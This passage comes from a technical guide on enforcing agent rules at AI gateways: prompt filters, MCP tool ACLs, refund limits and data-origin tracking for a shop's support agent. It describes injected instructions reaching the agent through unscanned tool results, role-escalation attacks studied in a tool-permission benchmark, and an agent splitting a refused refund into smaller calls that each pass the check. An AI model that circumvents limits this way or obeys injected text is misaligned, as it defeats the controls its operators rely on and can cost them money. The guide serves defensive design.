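The default has a more serious consequence for agents. Tool results enter the conversation under the role `tool`, so the guard doesn't scan them. Suppose a stranger writes instructions for the model into an order's delivery notes. When the agent calls `lookup_order`, the notes come back as a tool result, and the next model call includes them unscanned. An e-mail that the agent fetches with a tool also goes unscanned, but the guard does scan it if the application pastes it into a user message. Whether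 the guard scans outside text therefore depends on how the application's programmer chose to pass it to the model, and the programmer may not have known that the guard exists.

Since version 3.8, an operator can turn on `match_all_roles` to scan the other roles. This setting is better for an agent that reads outside text, but it also applies the patterns to the operator's own instructions. A system message that tells the model never to help with phishing would match the deny pattern "phish" and block every call. Conversely, if the system message contains an allowed phrase, every request passes the allow list.

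### Guards that compare meaning

The AI Semantic Prompt Guard plugin is meant to catch forbidden topics in any wording. It uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The operator writes example topics to allow and deny, and the plugin stores their embeddings in a database. For each request, the plugin embeds the prompt and looks for stored topics whose similarity to it passes a threshold.

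Kong's *Use AI Semantic Prompt Guard plugin to govern your LLM traffic* lists ten topics to allow and ten to deny, and sets a search threshold of 0.7. The guard would probably allow the complaint about the laptop, because its meaning is close to an allowed topic, system administration. Like the simpler guard, it returns status 400 when it refuses a prompt.

The guard can misjudge prompts because people ask about similar subjects with different intentions. In the tutorial, it allows "Cybersecurity best practices and incident response" and denies "Instructions on exploiting vulnerabilities or writing malware". An engineer who wants to patch a recent vulnerability might ask how it works, and that question is close to both topics. A looser threshold catches more disguised requests but also blocks more honest ones. The guard also calls an embedding model before each model call, which in the tutorial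 means sending the prompt to OpenAI.

### An outside classifier

The third kind of filter relies on a specialised service to make the decision. Kong's *AI Lakera Guard* describes a plugin for Lakera Guard, a commercial cloud service that checks text for unsafe content. In the first section's terms, Lakera is a policy decision point and Kong enforces its decisions.

The plugin can check the request before sending it to the model, and the complete answer before sending any of it to the client. For a streamed answer, it collects enough text to evaluate, has Lakera check that segment, and then forwards it. The customer may therefore have read the beginning of an answer before Lakera flags a later part. The request checks in Kong's sample logs take 72 and 78 milliseconds, which is little compared with the time a model needs to answer. The plugin gives clients the reason for a refusal only if the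 operator allows it. The inspected text is also available on Lakera's own platform, so the shop would be sharing its customers' messages with one more company.

The plugin reads only text, and Kong does not list tool-call arguments among the things it inspects. When the support agent's model proposes a refund, the answer's `content` field is `null` and the proposal is in `tool_calls`. A text filter may therefore find nothing to check in an answer that can cost the shop money.

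### How often filters are wrong

Kong's tutorials don't report error rates for their guards, and rates measured on someone else's traffic are only a limited guide to a shop's own. The shop needs to measure both the share of harmful prompts that the filter misses and the share of honest prompts that it blocks. When hostile messages are rare, even a low rate of wrongly blocked prompts can mean that most refusals are mistakes. Suppose a shop receives 10,000 customer messages a day, 20 of them hostile, and its filter catches 90% of the hostile messages and wrongly blocks 1% of the honest ones. The filter would stop 18 attacks, miss 2 and refuse about 100 honest messages, so roughly 85% of its refusals would be mistakes. These figures are invented, but hostile messages are rare in most customer support.

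The shop can get its own figures by testing the filter on a few hundred real messages and a set of messages it ought to refuse. It also helps to read the refusals afterwards. The Lakera plugin can log the content it blocks, and version 2.3.0 adds the same option to Kong's own two prompt guards.

Some failures come from software faults. The changelog for 2.3.0 lists a fault in which AI Prompt Guard's deny patterns never matched if they were anchored to the end of the prompt, because Kong had added a blank line there. After the fix, a deny pattern that includes the blank line as a workaround stops blocking. In another entry, the guard that checks answers by meaning compared the raw response from providers other than OpenAI, including its technical wrapping, and failed to block what it should have. Both guards were switched on and running when they failed, so a shop that relies on a filter should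 keep a set of prompts that it ought to block and send them through after every upgrade.

### What a CEL condition can read

An operator can attach a condition to a plugin so that it runs only for certain requests. Kong writes these conditions in CEL (Common Expression Language), a small language that several gateways use. For example, `http.headers.x_tier == "premium"` is true for requests with the header `x-tier: premium`. Kong lists the fields that an expression can use:

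| Subject | Fields |
|---|---|
| HTTP request | `http.method`, `http.host`, `http.path`, `http.path_segments`, `http.headers`, `http.headers_list`, `http.queries`, `http.queries_list` |
| Connection | `net.protocol`, `net.tls.sni`, `net.src.ip`, `net.src.port`, `net.dst.ip`, `net.dst.port` |
| Route and service | `id`, `name` and `tags` of each |
| Caller | `consumer` (`id`, `username`, `custom_id`, `tags`), `consumer_group` (`names`, `ids`), `principal` (`id`, `display_name`, `metadata`) |
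| Other plugins | `is_matched`, `priority`, `access_has_executed` |
| Values from earlier plugins | `kong.ctx.shared` |

Version 2.3.0 adds the type and groups of a principal, an identity in Kong's own directory. The request body is not on the list, so a condition can't read the model's name, the messages or the tools. (In agentgateway, a proxy for AI traffic, CEL expressions can depend on the body.)

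The last row offers a way around this. `kong.ctx.shared` is a table in which plugins leave values for those that run after them. A few lines of Lua in Pre-Function can read the body and put the model's name there:

```
plugins:
  - name: pre-function
    config:
      access:
        - |
          local body = kong.request.get_body("application/json")
          local model = type(body) == "table" and body.model
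          kong.ctx.shared.model = type(model) == "string" and model or ""
  - name: acl
    config:
      allow_when:
        - >-
          consumer.username == "support-agent" &&
          has(kong.ctx.shared.model) &&
          kong.ctx.shared.model == "gpt-5.6"
```

The `acl` plugin has accepted CEL expressions since AI Gateway 2.1.0 (September 2026). This sketch enforces rule A on a route that serves several models, where AI Proxy's fixed model name would be too strict. If Lua can't read the body, the model's name is an empty string and the rule rejects the call. The rule needs the `has()` test because reading a missing key from the shared table causes an error.

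The code could instead put the name in a request header, which a condition can also read. Kong's *AI Gateway V1 Documentation* lists a guide to copying the model's name into a header so that AI Proxy Advanced, a version of AI Proxy for several models, can use it. The shared table is safer for a security rule because a client can set the same header, and if the Lua code fails to overwrite it, the rule will use the client's value.

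Conditions carry a trap of their own: when a condition is false, Kong skips the plugin and lets the request continue. Suppose the shop pays for each Lakera check and wants to run it only on calls that contain tool results. If the Lua code sets a flag when it finds one, a body that it can't parse gets no flag and skips the check. The code should set a flag only when it has confirmed that there are no tool results:

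```
condition: '!has(kong.ctx.shared.no_tool_results)'
```

Now, if the Lua code fails, the shop runs an unnecessary check instead of missing a necessary one. For the same reason, a filter's condition should never depend on a header that the client may leave out.

### AI Gateway 2.x

In the older arrangement, one model can need a service, a route, AI Proxy Advanced and several more plugins. Kong's *AI Gateway 2.x concepts* introduces objects closer to what an operator has in mind. A model provider holds the credentials, a model holds the routing and access rules, and MCP servers and agents have their own objects. Plugins become policies with the same settings. The operator declares these objects in Konnect, Kong's cloud service, which creates the underlying routes and plugins. By default, prompts and answers pass through the gateway but not through Konnect, according to Kong's *AI Gateway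 architecture*. Companies that run Kong Gateway 3.x on their own machines can keep the older plugins.

Rule A becomes part of the model's definition, here shortened:

```
capabilities: ["generate"]
formats:
  - type: openai
targets:
  - name: gpt-5.6
    provider: my-openai-account
access:
  acls:
    allow: ["support-agent"]
```

Kong's *AI Models* explains that clients normally call the model by this object's name, and the gateway selects the real model from `targets`. This lets the shop replace the model without changing the agent, but it also means that every target counts as approved, even one added only as a fallback. Kong switches targets more cautiously than the NGINX demonstration does, because errors caused by the client don't trigger a switch unless the operator enables it.

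The operator can write `"*"` for capabilities and formats instead of listing them. With OpenAI as the provider, that opens about 25 routes, and later releases will add new capabilities automatically. This is the wrong default for a gateway meant to restrict calls, because it would replace the short list of open paths that protected the NGINX configuration with one that grows without anyone approving the additions.

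When several policies of the same type apply to a request, Kong runs only the most specific one. A consumer's policy replaces a consumer group's, which replaces a model's, which replaces the global one. If the security team sets a global AI Prompt Guard with a long deny list, and the support team later attaches a guard with three patterns to its agent, the global list stops applying to that agent and nobody gets an error. If a caller belongs to two groups that both have a guard, Kong uses the one from the group whose name comes first alphabetically, but it doesn't guarantee that this will stay the same.

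Attaching two guards of the same type to one model doesn't help, because only one takes effect and the operator can't control which, according to *AI Policies*. *AI Models*, however, suggests that a model can have several policies of one type. Since version 2.1.0, Kong can clone some plugins under new names so that both copies run, but it can't clone the content guards. The security team could use a different type of filter for its global rule, such as Lakera, because one type does not replace another. Otherwise each team has to copy the company's patterns into its own guard and keep them up to date.

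### What passthrough leaves unchecked

Version 2.2.0 added passthrough for providers whose formats Kong can't parse. Passthrough forwards request and response bodies byte for byte, while Kong still identifies the caller, adds the provider's key, counts requests and writes logs.

Without custom code, Kong can't apply rules that depend on the body of a call if the format is unfamiliar. It doesn't parse the model's name, so rule A holds only if the provider's key or address allows a single model. It doesn't parse the usage in the response either, so rule B can only limit the number of requests, with all the weaknesses of NGINX's `limit_req`. The prompt filters have no messages to search. A team could write Lua code to read the format, but it would have to do so for each rule.

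The `"*"` setting for formats does not include passthrough, so an operator has to select passthrough explicitly. An operator who does should give the route its own provider key and set a spending limit at the provider, because the gateway can no longer enforce one.

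## How can a gateway control which tools an agent may call?

Under rule C, the support agent must never call `delete_customer`. A gateway in front of the shop's MCP server is the natural place to enforce this, because every call to the shop's tools passes through it. The relevant MCP operations are `tools/list`, which the agent uses to fetch the tool definitions, and `tools/call`, which it uses to run a tool.

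A gateway can remove a tool such as `delete_customer` from the tool list, so that the model does not see it, and can refuse calls to that tool. It should do both. If it only refuses calls, the model still sees the tool and may waste tokens trying to call it. Removing the tool from the list does not stop the agent from sending its name, which may have appeared in an e-mail, been guessed by the model, or come from an old list the client kept. Old lists are likely to be common, since MCP servers now send each list with a lifetime during which clients may reuse it.

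### Hiding a tool or telling the model not to use it

The shop could skip the gateway and put rule C in the system message. Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, compared such instructions with a filtering proxy. The test used 507 tool definitions based on services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack, each tagged with a domain such as payments or analytics. Uppala wrote 200 tasks that tempt an agent from one domain to use a tool from another, 50 of each kind:

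- Direct: the task names the forbidden operation.
- Indirect: the task implies it, for example by mentioning users who should no longer have access.
- Role escalation: the user claims authority, for example as a chief financial officer who wants an urgent $5,000 refund.
- Multi-step: a harmless request leads into a forbidden one.

Each model saw between 71 and 182 tools and did every task under three conditions. It had no guidance, or a system message that listed the permitted tools and forbade all others, or a proxy that removed the forbidden tools from the list. Uppala measured the unauthorised invocation rate, the share of tasks in which the model chose a tool from the forbidden domain:

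| Model | No guidance | Instructions | Filtering proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, since the proxy never shows the forbidden tools and refuses any call that names one. The informative column is the middle one. Instructions worked well for Llama, fairly well for Haiku and badly for Qwen, so an operator can't assume that a prompt that restrains one model will restrain the next. (Uppala's abstract gives the 48–68% range as the rate for models with explicit instructions, but those figures come from the runs without guidance.)

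Role escalation was the most effective attack on models without instructions, with a success rate of 96% on Haiku. Instructions cut that to 22%. On Qwen, indirect tasks succeeded slightly more often with instructions (58%) than without (52%), a difference of only three tasks.

These rates probably overstate how often an ordinary agent would misbehave, because Uppala forced the models to call a tool in every task. In a follow-up, the models could choose to call no tool, and 100 requests could not be satisfied with the permitted tools. On those requests, Haiku with instructions called no tool 99% of the time. Llama called none 13% of the time with instructions and 29% with the proxy, while Qwen called none 35% of the time with instructions and 86% with the proxy. So even when the proxy hid the forbidden tools, Llama usually called a permitted tool that could not do the job. A support agent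 that can't find a way to delete an account might issue a refund instead, and rule C would not stop it.

Filtering also changed how well some models did permitted work. On 140 legitimate requests, Llama's success rate rose from 77.9% with instructions to 82.1% with the proxy, while Qwen's fell from 60.7% to 48.6% and Haiku's stayed near 19%. The proxy did not block any permitted calls, and Uppala attributes the differences to the changed set of visible tools. A team should therefore rerun its ordinary test cases after it starts filtering.

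The proxy added little delay. Across 1,000 requests for the tool list, it took a median of 1.5 milliseconds and 4.4 milliseconds at the 99th percentile, mostly for a database query. Uppala ran everything on one machine, so a busy network would add to these times. Uppala also estimates that putting an allowlist of 500 tools in the instructions takes about 25,000 tokens in every request, which would use up the hourly allowance in rule B after eight calls.

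Uppala tested one prompt template and three fairly small models, so the percentages are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. The case for the proxy doesn't depend on them, but its threat model assumes that the agents' identity tokens are genuine and that nobody has tampered with the tool registry. The proxy offers no defence against an attacker who steals the key that signs the tokens or plants instructions in a tool's description. It also doesn't cover delegation. If the support agent asks a second agent with wider permissions to delete an account, the gateway allows the call because the second agent is permitted to make it.

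### What changed in MCP in July 2026

When tool names appeared only in the request body, few companies wrote rules about them. Körbächer (2026) reports in *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28* that MCP traffic went ungoverned in most cases he has seen.

Under the version of November 2025, a client began with an `initialize` request. The server answered with a session ID, and the client had to send that ID with every later call, which tied it to one instance of the server. The release candidate from Model Context Protocol (2026) removed both the handshake and the session, and the final version of 28 July kept that change. Each request now carries what the server needs to process it:

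| Information | November 2025 version | July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol version, client's name and capabilities | Exchanged once, in the handshake | In the `_meta` field of every request |
| Session ID | Header on every request after the handshake | Removed |
| Method and tool name | Body | Body, `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` headers |
| Arguments that the server has marked | Body | Body and `Mcp-Param-` headers |

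The client's name in `_meta` is only the client's own claim, so a rule about who may call a tool should use the identity from the API key or access token.

A server that has to keep state between calls can issue a handle, such as a `basket_id`, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. Körbächer warns that a prompt injection could read and reuse the handle, so a server with authentication should check on every call that the handle belongs to the caller.

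With the tool's name in a header, NGINX can enforce rule C without a script:

```
map "$http_mcp_protocol_version|$http_mcp_method|$http_mcp_name" $mcp_ok {
    default                                0;
    "2026-07-28|server/discover|"          1;
    "2026-07-28|tools/list|"               1;
    "2026-07-28|tools/call|lookup_order"   1;
    "2026-07-28|tools/call|issue_refund"   1;
}

server {
    listen 443 ssl;
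    location = /mcp {
        if ($mcp_ok = 0) { return 403; }
        proxy_pass http://shop-tools;
    }
}
```

The map permits calls to two tools, plus the tool list request and `server/discover`, which a client uses to learn what the server supports. NGINX rejects everything else, including calls to any tool the shop adds later. If the agent needs another MCP method, the operator has to add a line for it.

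Checking the version number lets the gateway refuse older traffic, for which servers don't have to check the headers against the body. Körbächer suggests sending that traffic to a route that reads the body instead of refusing it. His sample configuration for agentgateway checks the version on only one of two routes. A request without the region header goes to the other route, which doesn't check the version, so every route that relies on these headers should have the check.

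Listing the permitted tools is safer than blocking specific ones, such as `delete_customer`. Clients encode some header values in Base64, and Körbächer notes that a rule has to decode them before comparing. A deny rule that checks only for the plain-text name would let an encoded name through, while a map of permitted tools rejects any value it doesn't contain.

These rules don't change the tool list, because it is in the response body. The model still receives `delete_customer` in the list and may try to call it. The shop should also send its MCP server a request whose header and body don't match, and confirm that the server rejects it.

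### How Kong handles MCP traffic

Kong can check the list as well as the call. Kong's *AI MCP Proxy* describes an Enterprise plugin, available since Kong Gateway 3.12, that parses MCP messages and therefore doesn't have to trust the headers. It has four modes:

| Mode | What Kong does |
|---|---|
| `passthrough-listener` | Forwards MCP requests to an existing MCP server |
| `conversion-listener` | Presents paths of a REST API (an ordinary web API) as tools and accepts calls to them |
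| `conversion-only` | Defines such tools but leaves another route to publish them |
| `listener` | Publishes tools from several sources at one address |

AI Gateway 2.x adds `upstream-server`, which makes an existing MCP server's tools available to a listener.

The shop already has an MCP server, so it would use `passthrough-listener`. If a company has only a REST API, Kong can match each tool call to an operation in the API's description, send an ordinary HTTP request and wrap the response in MCP's format. The operator defines each tool in the configuration, so the simplest way to enforce rule C in this mode is to leave out `delete_customer`.

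Converting a tool call into a web request adds a risk, because the model's arguments become part of a web address. The changelog for Kong's *AI MCP Proxy* lists a path traversal bug, fixed in December 2025 for version 3.13 and in February 2026 for 3.12. With such a bug, an order number containing `../` might turn a permitted lookup into a request for a different path.

### Default and per-tool lists

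Since version 3.13, the plugin has had two levels of ACL. The default ACL applies to every tool that has no ACL of its own. Kong evaluates an ACL in this order:

1. If the caller or one of its groups is on the deny list, Kong refuses the request.
2. If there is an allow list and the caller is not on it, Kong refuses the request.
3. Otherwise the request goes through. This includes the case where the operator has configured no lists at all.

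Suppose the shop also has a back-office agent that may delete accounts, and a group called `suspended` for agents under investigation. With the `key-auth` plugin on the same route to identify callers, the configuration could look like this:

```
plugins:
  - name: ai-mcp-proxy
    route: shop-mcp
    config:
      mode: passthrough-listener
      include_consumer_groups: true
      default_acl:
        - scope: tools
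          allow: [support, back-office]
          deny: [suspended]
      tools:
        - name: lookup_order
          description: Return the details of an order
        - name: issue_refund
          description: Pay money back
        - name: delete_customer
          description: Erase a customer's account
          acl:
            allow: [back-office]
            deny: [suspended]
      logging:
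        log_audits: true
```

When the support agent calls `delete_customer`, Kong identifies the agent by its key and loads its groups. The tool has its own ACL, and `support` is not on the allow list, so Kong logs the attempt and returns status 403 without forwarding the request to the MCP server.

The second `deny: [suspended]` looks redundant but is necessary, because a tool's own ACL replaces the default instead of adding to it. The table compares this configuration with two shorter ones that an operator might write for `delete_customer`:

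| Caller's groups | Default ACL (`lookup_order`) | Only `deny: [support]` | Only `allow: [back-office]` | Both lists, as above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `support` | Allowed | 403 | 403 | 403 |
| `back-office` | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| `suspended` | 403 | Allowed | 403 | 403 |
| `back-office` and `suspended` | 403 | Allowed | Allowed | 403 |
| None | 403 | Allowed | 403 | 403 |

The most literal translation of rule C, `deny: [support]`, gives the worst result. It blocks the support agent but lets every other caller with a valid key, including suspended agents, use the most dangerous tool. The allow list is much better, but it fails if the shop suspends the back-office agent without removing it from its old group. That agent would lose access to the harmless lookup but could still delete accounts.

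In Kong's tutorial *Control MCP tool access with Consumer and Consumer Group ACLs*, the default ACL denies a `suspended` group, but it never applies to a tool call because all five tools have their own ACLs. The suspended user in the example is blocked only because she is on none of the allow lists. If she were also a developer, she could call three of the five tools.

The shop may not be able to add the second list in AI Gateway 2.x. According to Kong's *AI MCP Servers*, each ACL takes either an allow list or a deny list, not both, so the shop would have to remove a suspended agent from its other groups as well.

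With the configuration above, the default ACL applies to any new tool that the shop adds without its own ACL, so the support agent can use that tool immediately. The shop can prevent this by removing `support` from the default and adding it to the ACLs of `lookup_order` and `issue_refund`.

### The filtered list, the refusal and the log

When an agent asks for the tool list, Kong returns status 200 with only the tools that the caller may use. Kong's documentation is unclear about which ACLs it uses to filter the list. In the step-by-step description, Kong mentions only the default ACL, under which the support agent would still see `delete_customer`. Elsewhere, Kong says that a tool's own ACL overrides the default for discovery too. The changelog supports the second description, since version 3.13.0.1 fixed a bug in listener mode that showed callers tools that a per-tool ACL denied them. The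 shop can check by requesting the list with the support agent's key.

A filtered list should also stay out of shared caches. Under the July revision, a server can mark a list as public, which lets intermediaries store it and serve it to everyone. When Kong generates the list itself and an ACL filters it by caller, Kong rejects that setting. Kong does not offer the setting in passthrough mode, so the shop should make sure its MCP server marks the list as private.

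Since version 3.14, Kong has returned HTTP status 403 when it refuses a tool call. Earlier versions returned an MCP error for invalid parameters, which could have led a model to retry with different arguments. Alerts that match the old error may need updating after an upgrade.

With `log_audits` on, Kong records every attempted tool call, whether or not it succeeded. These entries are more useful when the gateway also filters the list of tools the agent receives. If the support agent has never received a definition of `delete_customer` but still calls it, the name came from somewhere else, perhaps a stranger's e-mail, and someone should read that conversation. Kong can also log full requests and responses, but advises operators to do so only while debugging because the logs may contain sensitive data.

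AI Gateway 2.x can also limit how often agents call a tool:

```
rate_limiting:
  limits:
    - tool: issue_refund
      limit: 30
      window_size: 86400
```

This limit allows 30 refunds a day, of any size, across all callers combined. Each gateway node keeps its own count, so a shop with two nodes could issue 60 a day. The limit counts requests, not completed refunds. Under the July revision, a server can answer a call by asking for confirmation, and the client then repeats the call with the answer attached, so a refund that needs confirmation would probably count twice.

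### What Kong leaves out

Kong lists guardrails as unsupported for MCP requests and responses, so none of its filters checks a tool's result on the way to the agent. AI Prompt Guard also skips tool results by default, so a shop that installs both plugins with their default settings has no filter on the text that strangers write into its orders.

An MCP server can add an annotation that marks a tool as destructive, and some clients then ask the user for confirmation, but Kong does not act on the annotation. Kong's ACLs allow or deny a call based only on the caller and the tool name, so they can't limit the amount of a refund or take account of what the agent has read.

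Access rules are easier to get wrong when a gateway combines several MCP servers behind one address. In the older plugin, the listener has no ACL and relies on those of its sources. Kong's *Enforce ACLs on aggregated MCP servers* warns that without `include_consumer_groups: true`, the listener can't pass on the caller's groups and the rules don't work correctly. In AI Gateway 2.x, the operator sets ACLs on the listener itself, which does not inherit its sources' default ACLs. If two servers offer a tool with the same name, Kong normally prefixes the tool's name with the server's, so operators should retest the rules for existing tools whenever they add a server.

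### API7's rules start from the caller

API7, a commercial gateway built on Apache APISIX, arranges the same information the other way round. Kong's configuration lists the callers for each tool, while API7's *MCP Tools ACL* shows rules that list the tools for each caller. Rules A to E are all about one agent, so this format suits the shop well:

```
"mcp-tools-acl": {
  "rules": [
    {"allow_tools": ["lookup_order", "issue_refund"]}
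  ]
}
```

Attaching this to the support agent removes `delete_customer` from the agent's tool list and makes the gateway refuse calls to it with a 403. A rule can have a condition, such as the request's route. API7 checks the rules in order and applies only the first match.

The plugin fails open in two cases. If every rule has a condition and none of the conditions is true, the caller can use every tool. The same happens if the gateway has not identified the caller, for instance because someone removed the authentication plugin from the route. An operator should therefore end each set of rules with an unconditional rule, and test the route without a key. Rules set on a caller replace those set on the route, so a company-wide ban set on the route does not apply to any agent that has its own rules.

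### Why access tokens are often too broad

Many services already limit what a program may do through OAuth scopes, which are labels on an access token that name the permissions a user has granted. A scope often covers many operations, because the service designed it for applications whose behaviour programmers had fixed in advance. A gateway can add finer control by allowing or blocking each tool separately.

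According to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*, for example, the `repo` scope gives read and write access to code in public and private repositories, and also covers collaborators, invitations, webhooks, and organisations' projects and team memberships. No scope on the list permits only reading private code, so an agent that needs to read one private file gets a token that can also change the code and invite collaborators. GitHub does require a separate scope for deleting a repository, which is one of the most dangerous operations.

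GitHub's MCP server hides tools that a token's scopes don't allow, but only for the older "classic" tokens. With newer fine-grained tokens, the server shows every tool and the API refuses forbidden calls (GitHub, 2026). Even for classic tokens, the filter is a convenience, because the API still checks each call. According to *PAT Scope Filtering*, Glama's copy of GitHub's documentation, the server hides `create_or_update_file` if the token lacks `repo`, but shows all tools if it can't determine the token's scopes. In that case the model sees tools it can't use, but the agent gains no permissions.

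A gateway ACL can limit what an agent does with such a token by permitting `get_file_contents` and refusing every tool that writes. The gateway has to hold the token, as it does the shop's OpenAI key, because an agent that held it could bypass the ACL. Kong can add the token to each request on the way to the MCP server. Its Token Vault gives each user or agent a separate short-lived credential, so GitHub can still identify the caller.

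Kong can also base an ACL on a claim in the access token, including its scopes, but the result may depend on the client's MCP version. For clients on the July revision, a broad scope satisfies a rule that names a narrower one, while for older clients the two must match exactly. Updating an agent's MCP library could therefore give the agent access to a tool that Kong previously denied it, without any change to the rule or the token.

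## Which rules about an agent's actions are beyond a gateway?

Rule C was within a gateway's reach because the caller's identity and the tool's name both arrive with the request. Other rules need more. The table orders them by the information they need:

| Information | Example for the support agent | Does a general-purpose gateway have it? | Custom code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | Use only the Chat Completions path | Yes | None |
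| Caller | Only the support agent may use this route | Yes, from the key or token | None |
| Tool name | Rule C | Yes, in front of the MCP server | None, or a few lines of configuration |
| Argument value | Rule D | Yes, if it reads the body | About 20 lines |
| Earlier calls in the task | Look up an order before refunding it | Only what it has stored itself | A script, and a store that all gateway machines share |
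| Origin of the data | Rule E | No, unless the application labels the data | The same, plus changes to the application |
| Purpose of the action | Refund only what the customer asked for | No | A second model that judges the conversation |

### A limit on one refund

For rule D, NGINX has to read the body of the MCP call. The function below runs under `js_access`, like the earlier check on the model's name, and the shop attaches it to the `/mcp` location:

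```
async function check_refund(r) {
    try {
        const msg = await r.readRequestJSON();
        if (msg.method === "server/discover" || msg.method === "tools/list") {
            return;
        }
        if (msg.method === "tools/call") {
            const name = msg.params.name;
            const args = msg.params.arguments;
            if (name === "lookup_order") {
                return;
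            }
            if (name === "issue_refund" && Number.isInteger(args.amount)
                    && args.amount > 0 && args.amount <= 100) {
                return;
            }
        }
    } catch (e) {
        r.error("refund check failed: " + e.message);
    }
    r.return(403);
}
```

A refund of $60 goes through and a refund of $5,000 gets a 403. The function also enforces rule C by reading the tool's name from the body and letting only two tools through. In Kong, the same test would take a similar amount of Lua in Pre-Function.

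A programmer might write the rule the other way round and refuse a call only if `args.amount > 100`. In JavaScript that comparison is false when the amount is missing or is text such as "$5,000", so the call would go through and the payout would depend on how the MCP server reads the value. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in rules that a language model wrote for an agent. One rule restricted a misnamed parameter and left the real one unrestricted. Checking the rule against the tool's definition would have caught the mistake.

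The check also depends on the tool's current definition. If the shop later adds an optional `currency` argument, the script will pass a refund of 100 pounds. A stricter version would reject any argument it wasn't written to handle, and any request body with two `amount` fields.

If the MCP server marks `amount` for copying into a header, the limit needs no script. A condition in Kong could read:

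```
http.headers.mcp_param_amount != null &&
http.headers.mcp_param_amount.matches("^([1-9][0-9]?|100)$")
```

Kong treats a header as text and lists no function that converts text to a number, so the operator has to write the limit as a pattern. The pattern needs `^` and `$` because Kong accepts a match on any part of the text, so without them it would accept 5000, which contains 50. Like every rule on these headers, this one relies on the MCP server to compare the header with the body.

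### Three refunds of $100

Suppose order 8841 cost $300 and everything in it arrived broken. The agent calls `issue_refund` with 300, and the gateway refuses. The agent passes the refusal to the model, but the customer is still waiting for $300. If the model's input includes the limit, it may well issue three refunds of $100, and each one passes the check. Nobody intended to evade rule D; the model found another way to finish its task, which people usually want from an agent.

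Agents adapt to refusals. Tiffany and colleagues ran an agent on Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 long tasks with more than 600 tools, and it resolved 84% of its blocked actions within one retry. Most of those retries may have been proper corrections, but a check that looks at one call at a time can't distinguish a correction from a refund split across several calls.

The rule therefore needs a running total, and the shop has to decide what to add up. The order is the easiest choice because every refund call contains its number. In the script, these lines replace the `return` for `issue_refund`:

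```
const key = "order:" + args.order_id;
if (ngx.shared.refunds.incr(key, args.amount, 0) <= 100) {
    return;
}
ngx.shared.refunds.incr(key, -args.amount, 0);   // undo, then refuse
```

The script adds the amount before it compares, so two refunds that arrive together can't both pass on the old total. The first refund of $100 goes through and the next two get a 403.

The script's refund totals can still be wrong. If the MCP server treats "8841" and "08841" as the same order, the script keeps two totals for it, so the script should also accept only one format for order numbers. If the server fails to pay a refund after the gateway has approved the call, the total still includes that refund and a retry gets a 403. The script could read the server's response and subtract failed refunds, but a timeout leaves it unclear whether the refund was paid. The totals also have to survive restarts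 and apply across all gateway machines for as long as the shop accepts returns.

Limiting the total refunded per order still allows $100 in refunds on each of ten orders. A limit per customer would be better, but the refund call doesn't identify the customer, so the gateway would have to look up the order's owner in the shop's database. The refund tool already has access to that database, so it is the better place to keep the running total. The gateway's limit on single refunds is a useful second check.

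### Rules about the order of calls

The order number also lets a gateway enforce some rules about sequence. To require a lookup before each refund, the script can record the number from each `lookup_order` call and block a refund for any order it hasn't recorded recently.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder case. In a customer-service benchmark, the agent must confirm who the customer is before it opens an order. In one test, a customer asked to return a camera, and an agent supervised by a second model read out the order's details without confirming the customer's identity. To check this rule, software has to confirm that the result of the earlier identity check matches the name of the order's owner.

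A gateway could read the identity result as it passes from the MCP server to the agent. But the support agent handles many customers at once under one key, so the gateway can't determine which customer the next `lookup_order` is for. It would need a way to identify which calls belong to the same task.

### What rule E would take

Rule E forbids refunds after the agent has read an outside e-mail in the same task. The e-mail passes through the gateway in a model call and the refund in an MCP call. The two requests have different addresses and formats, and only the support agent's identity is certain to appear in both. If the gateway linked the requests by that identity, one outside e-mail would block refunds to every customer.

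To connect the two, the shop would have to build something like this:

1. The application creates a task number for each conversation and sends it in a header with every model call and every MCP call.
2. When a model call contains an outside e-mail, the application says so in a second header.
3. On the model route, the gateway stores the fact that this task has read outside text.
4. On the MCP route, the gateway looks up the task before each refund and refuses if it finds that mark.

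The gateway needs a few lines of njs in NGINX, or some Lua and an outside store in Kong, whose shared table lasts for only one request. The application has to send the same task number on its model calls and its MCP calls, which is harder to get right. If a bug makes the numbers differ, the gateway finds no mark and the rule stops working without an error. The gateway should therefore refuse a refund for any task number it hasn't seen on the model route.

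A correct task number doesn't help if text from one task can reach another. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a personal agent, OpenClaw, that serves several people in separate sessions but keeps one memory for all of them. If the support agent had such a memory, it could save a stranger's instructions in one task and act on them in another.

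The shop also has to decide what counts as outside text. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) tested FIDES, a system that tracks where an agent's data comes from, and labelled a data field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. An attack through the body of one e-mail made the bodies of all e-mails untrusted. By that standard, the delivery notes in the shop's orders are untrusted too, because customers write them. The agent would then read outside text every time it looked up an order, and a version of rule E that covered all outside text would block nearly every refund.

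The gateway would not need the task number if it worked only on the model route. If the agent resends the whole conversation, one exchange contains both the e-mail, in the request, and the proposed refund, in the answer, so a script could drop the proposal. The script would still need a label on the e-mail, and it would fail whenever the request leaves out part of the history.

The last row of the table, purpose, has no such partial answer. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of an assistant with a `send_money` tool. Calling the tool is right if the user asked it to "refund the person who sent me money last week", but amounts to theft if the user only asked for a summary of the inbox. A fixed rule has to allow both calls or forbid both. A gateway could send the conversation to another model and ask whether the payment fits the request, but that model would be judging text, so it would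 have the same error rates and exposure to hostile instructions as prompt filters.

### Tools on the agent's own machine

When a coding agent edits a file or runs a shell command on a laptop, the action never crosses the network. A gateway on the model route receives the proposed command in the model's response and can try to block it there. It receives the output in the next model call, after the command has run.

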